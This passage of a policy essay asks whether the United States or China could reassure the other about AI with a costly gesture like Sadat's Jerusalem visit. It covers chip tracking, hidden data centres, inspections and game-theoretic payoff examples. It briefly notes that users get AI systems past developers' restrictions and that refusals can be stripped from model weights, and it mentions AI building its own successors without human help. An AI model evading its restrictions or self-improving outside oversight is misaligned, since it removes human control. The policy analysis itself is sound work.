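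Monitors at a major computing site would keep providing evidence after the ceremony. Israeli trust in Egypt fell within eight weeks of Sadat's visit, when the public had little evidence beyond speeches and press reports. Monitors could report each month whether the owner was still keeping its promises about the site, and they could notice a change of policy under a new leader. The host could expel them, as Egypt expelled United Nations troops in 1967, but that would itself be a warning.

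Monitors might learn too much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so closely integrated that inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor, because a state could train it at sites that did no military work. But detailed knowledge of those sites could help a rival attack them, so a government would have more reason to admit monitors if both sides had already made Mazarr's pledge.

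A hostile state could open one site for show and do its secret work at another. This would be fairly hard to do on a large scale at present because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett. But governments may be unwilling to let a rival look for chips in their military facilities, and opening a single site elsewhere would not show what was happening in those facilities.

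In a proposal they call speculative, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States place a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and go on using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost, since the United States would recover most of the chips' value by keeping its word. It would also be more than a promise, because the United States could lose the chips by breaking its word, whether or not American voters punished their president.

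Patell and Guest see several problems with this. The United States might refuse to put enough chips abroad to matter, and any number it accepted might look trivial once AI had made the country much richer. It might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and its rival at the same time. Both governments would have to trust the host, which would gain a good deal of power over the United States.

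Trump or Xi could combine these acts by traveling to the other's capital, announcing that his country had switched off its largest training site, and inviting the other's inspectors to see the site and stay there. Like Sadat's visit, this would be public, surprising and politically risky, but it would also give the rival something to check afterwards, which Sadat's visit did not. It could still fail if the inspectors suspected there were other sites, or if the rival leader preferred to win.

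Sadat could order his own plane to Jerusalem, but private companies own the leading American computing sites, so an American president would need their cooperation or the legal power to overrule them. Some people in those companies might welcome a request to cooperate. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

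## The case that AI offers no such gesture

Sadat asked Israelis to believe in Egypt's good intentions when neither army was about to become much stronger. AI may make either the United States or China much stronger than the other. If one of them expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it has good reason to look peaceful until it has one, whatever it intends to do afterwards.

### A hostile state can afford to wait

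Yoder finds this pattern among rising powers generally. A rising state with hostile aims has to behave well while stronger states can still punish it or try to stop its rise. In the early 2000s China did little to upset the American-led order, but it would have acted the same way if it had planned to overturn that order later. American observers therefore learned little about its aims from its good behaviour.

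This power shift problem is worse when the prize is a decisive advantage. An example with invented figures, based on a model by Patell and Guest, illustrates this. Suppose China will go to war to stop American AI development unless the United States makes a costly gesture of restraint. War would reduce the United States' payoff by 100. Dominating China later would add 500 to the payoff of a hostile United States and nothing to that of a restrained one. The table shows the payoffs for both types if the gesture reduces the payoff of whichever type makes it by m.

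| | Makes the gesture | Makes no gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained United States | −m | −100 |
| Hostile United States | 500 − m | −100 |

A restrained United States will make the gesture if its sunk cost is below 100, since war would be worse. A hostile one will make it at any sunk cost below 600. At 60, both make the gesture and China learns nothing. At 150, only the hostile one does, so raising the sunk cost deters the restrained one first. Patell and Guest prove that in their model no sunk cost, however large, can separate the two.

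A hostile Egypt had much less to gain by waiting. If it had recovered Sinai by pretending to want peace, its army could have moved closer to Israeli towns, but it would still have faced the Israeli army that turned back its attack in 1973. The quarrel with Syria also made Sadat's gesture more harmful to a hostile Egypt than to a peaceful one, while the gesture in the example would harm a hostile United States and a peaceful one equally.

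The best reply is that a gesture can make a state less dangerous without showing what the state wants. Suppose the United States halted most of its AI training for long enough to lose its lead. A hostile United States might agree to this to avoid a war, so China would learn nothing about American intentions, but it would have less reason to fear them.

Yoder also thinks partly credible signals are possible while power is shifting, if the receiver helps. The receiver could impose some limits on the rising state however well it behaved, so a hostile state would gain less by pretending to be peaceful. On this reasoning, Washington should keep some of its chip controls even after a Chinese gesture, although the controls make China suspicious. The receiver could also pull back from a region and watch how the rising state used its new freedom.

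### Leaders who change their minds

A leader whose restraint is genuine may still change his mind or lose office. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Signalling models usually leave it out by assuming that a state's aims stay fixed. A rival may expect a leader's ambitions to grow as domination comes within reach. Nobody has ever held that much power, so a leader's past conduct is a poor guide to what he would do with it.

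Their model also shows how much of this risk a rival can accept. Suppose China is certain that the United States is restrained today. War would cost China 100, and American domination would cost it 1,000. If p is the probability that the United States turns hostile before it gains its advantage, China does better to keep the peace only if:

1,000p ≤ 100, or p ≤ 10 percent

If the chance of a change is 3 percent a year and the advantage is four years away, p is about 11 percent. At that probability, China would go to war even though it believed the gesture completely.

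Policy can change much faster than that. About a week after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He may not have changed his aims, since the summit had produced only an incident channel and a dialogue. But a Chinese official who had taken the summit as a sign of American goodwill would have had to reconsider.

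The calculation assumes that China has to decide only once. In practice it could wait and watch, and Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy would help by giving it new evidence of American aims. Waiting works only while China can still protect itself if the evidence begins to suggest hostile aims.

Begin raised the type shift problem in December 1977, when he reminded Carter that Sadat was mortal. After Sadat's murder, Mubarak and later Morsi kept the treaty, but both inherited its limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai. A president who inherited a decisive advantage in AI would face no comparable limits unless someone had put them in place beforehand.

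### What a rival can see

Sadat kept his promise by landing in Israel, and anyone with a television could watch him do it. A pause in AI training is harder to verify, because engineers can continue the same work at another site.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre has to be before outsiders stop noticing it. A site with 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on such a small building. One program that analyses satellite images detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

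A government trying to hide a site could conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to hide. Barnett estimates the same range for the number of chips needed to train a leading model. There may also be enough missing chips to fill such sites. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each.

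AI research is even harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A country could therefore stop its large training runs and keep looking for ways to make the next ones smaller, although it would need more chips to test which ideas work at full scale.

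Counting chips can also mislead governments about a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost much less than its American competitors. Spying might reveal some of what chip counts miss, but a government that catches foreign spies in its laboratories may conclude that they came to steal the technology.

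The best answer to these doubts is to track chips from the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips. Three firms make the special memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips. Inspectors could trace each new chip to a monitored data centre, though they would still have to find the chips already in use.

People who know about a secret project can also reveal it. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could help to advance the most capable AI, and puts whistleblowers at the top of a list of ways to discover hidden work. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, or asylum for their families. Whistleblowers will help less as AI systems take over the research, because software is easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists.

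Israelis could see Sadat but not what his army was planning, which is why there was a scare the day before he landed. The peace treaty later made Egyptian plans easier to judge by limiting tanks, which monitors could count in the open desert. In AI, only the chips in large data centres are nearly as easy to count.

### Whether a president can bind the companies

An American president who promised to halt a private company's training run would need the power to enforce the promise. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order proposing a voluntary framework for reviewing leading AI models. The order created no licensing system, and courts would quickly block one that had no basis in statute, according to the law and security site Just Security. The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). When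 Trump rejected working with China that October, he announced another voluntary accord, signed by the leaders of six large technology companies.

Companies have still found the government hard to refuse. In June 2026 it used export control law against an Anthropic model already on the market, a decision that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls entirely arbitrary. Later that month OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted customers, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

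These cases show that a president can keep a model from customers, but not that he can stop a company from training one, which would matter more to China. A president could also easily drop informal pressure without telling anyone, so a halt that depended on it would be weak evidence of lasting restraint.

Patell and Guest think the objection about companies is less serious than it looks. Their main concern is whether the United States would attack a rival, and the government would make that decision even if it bought the technology from a private developer. A president could therefore promise restraint in how the armed forces use AI without asking the companies to stop anything.

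Xi would probably have less trouble with Chinese companies, which have close ties to the state and a duty to assist it, as AI Frontiers notes. Americans might therefore believe he could order a halt, but they would find it harder to check whether he had.

Sadat's army obeyed him, but Vajpayee's trip to Lahore failed partly because his host could not guarantee that Pakistan's generals would comply. An American president could avoid that weakness by gaining firmer control over AI developers through an act of Congress. This would be slower and less dramatic than a flight to Beijing, but better evidence of lasting restraint.

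### Trust in a state with superintelligence

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject any reliance on trust. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could design new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might overcome their nuclear deterrents. They write that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

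Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). States would tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage, above all letting AI systems develop their own successors without human help. They expect such threats to lead to cooperation, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to let others see that its projects are harmless. They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

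Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim also applies only to a state that is already the only one with superintelligence, whereas Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build it. China could reasonably believe that the United States was keeping such an agreement even if it would not trust the United States with superintelligence.

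There are also reasons to doubt that any country could gain so much power unnoticed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, the policy institute where Guest works, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival intervened. If the decisive progress took months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond.

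Deterrence also has an observability problem. A government might mistake a rival's new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it, or fail to notice a real bid. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing for superintelligence and would exist without their plan. They are probably right, but sabotage, like a gesture, still depends on governments being able to see what their rivals are doing.

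Egypt and Israel also reached peace partly through deterrence, so neither had to trust the other with the power to destroy it unopposed. Their 1973 war showed each how much damage the other could do, and when Begin gave up Sinai, Israel kept the forces it would need if Egypt broke its word.

### Small steps

Another alternative to a grand gesture is to begin with modest cooperation that neither government would find threatening. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends this in *Beyond the AI Race* and thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic. Xiao suggests that American and Chinese experts compare how they test AI for safety, agree on what their terms mean, and rehearse responses to AI failures. The two governments could also set up a way to communicate when nobody knows what caused an incident.

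Xiao mainly worries that one government will mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and that the speed of AI will leave little time to check. An incident channel would help even if each government assumed the other was hostile. Israel and Egypt would have benefited from one on 18 November 1977, when each was reacting to the other's manoeuvres.

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is a step of this kind. So is the dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported. Steps that require so little of a government reveal very little about its aims, because a hostile state would also like to avoid an accidental war. Their value lies in preventing accidents and giving officials practice working together.

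It may be hard to get from talks about terminology to inspections. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) attributes the difficulty partly to diplomatic culture. Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while Chinese officials more often want trust before they cooperate on sensitive technology. If so, Chinese officials may discuss terminology for years and still refuse to let anyone into a data centre.

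Supporters of a dramatic gesture can reply that it might supply the trust that Chinese officials want first. But Xiao calls strategic trust over AI unrealistic under current conditions and recommends cooperating on shared risks in ways that do not require it.

The Egyptian case supports both limited steps and dramatic gestures, at different stages. Egypt and Israel first took limited steps, in the disengagement agreements of 1974 and 1975, and Sadat turned to a dramatic gesture only when diplomacy had stalled. The United States and China have barely begun to take small steps, so it is too early to say that such steps have failed.

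### Limiting what a future leader can do

If a gesture cannot show what a future government will want, a state can try to restrict what that government can do. Patell and Guest call a step that makes a hostile act very difficult or impossible a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lacked the ability to design devastating weapons, or that refused to use it against another country even when their operators ordered them to. Since the restriction would not depend on anyone's good intentions, a change of president would matter much less.

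Nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably. Users often get AI systems to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove its refusals. A system that helped with ordinary science might produce discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. Even if the United States solved these problems, China would still have to check the systems it knew about and satisfy itself that there were no others.

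Narrower guarantees may be more practical. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that would shut themselves off outside a permitted area. Such a weapon would only have to detect its own location, whereas one that could fire only in self-defence would have to determine who had started a war, and both sides would have reason to feed it false information. Even so, restricting a few weapons would reassure nobody if the rest of the arsenal stayed unrestricted.

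The treaty's limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai were a partial guarantee, since they would have slowed an attack without making it impossible. Israel accepted them, which suggests that an incomplete AI guarantee could also be useful, though it would probably have to give the rival some time to respond.

### When a rival is unsure how powerful AI will be

Patell and Guest think that doubts about whether a decisive advantage is coming would make a rival easier to reassure. Such doubts also weaken the type shift problem. In the earlier example, China could accept at most a 10 percent chance that the United States would turn hostile, because it took the American advantage for granted. If China instead thinks the United States has only a 25 percent chance of ever gaining that advantage, it can accept up to a 40 percent chance of American hostility, since 0.25 × 0.40 is 10 percent.

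A gesture therefore has to change the other side's beliefs much less. If China starts out 60 percent sure that the United States is hostile, an American gesture has to lower that only to 40 percent, rather than to 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, a restrained United States would then have to be 2.25 times as likely as a hostile one to make the gesture, rather than 13.5 times.

Uncertainty does not make a sunk cost more revealing, though. In the first example, a hostile United States with a 25 percent chance of winning 500 would give up as much as 225 to avoid war, while a restrained one would give up at most 100. China's doubts could also disappear as AI improves, so reassurance that was enough one year might not be enough the next.

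### An act too expensive to fake

The disagreement is about whether any act involving AI could be both visible to a rival and too great a sacrifice for a hostile state to fake. Spending money or giving up computing time does not seem to be enough, because a state that expects to dominate the world can justify giving up more than one that does not. The loss would have to fall mainly on a state that was cheating, and before the cheating succeeded.

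Opening a country to surprise inspection comes closest to such a gesture. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, although Scher notes that no member has ever used it. An American or Chinese leader could offer the same right for AI, and publicly promise that anyone who reported a secret project could leave the country safely with their family. Any government that did this would give up some commercial and military secrets, but a dishonest one would also risk having its secret project exposed while its rival could still stop it.

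The earlier figures give an idea of how good the inspections would have to be. A hostile state gains 500 if its secret project succeeds and loses 100 if inspectors find the project and the rival goes to war. If d is the chance of discovery, cheating does not pay when:

100d > 500(1 − d), or d > 5/6

The inspectors would need about an 83 percent chance of finding the project. If nuclear weapons still protected the rival, so that success was worth only 50, a 33 percent chance would be enough.

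Nobody knows what the real chance would be. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest that it would be fairly high for a site with 100,000 chips and very low for one with 1,000. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous system needs, so an offer of inspections that would be hard to fake today may be easy to fake within a few years.
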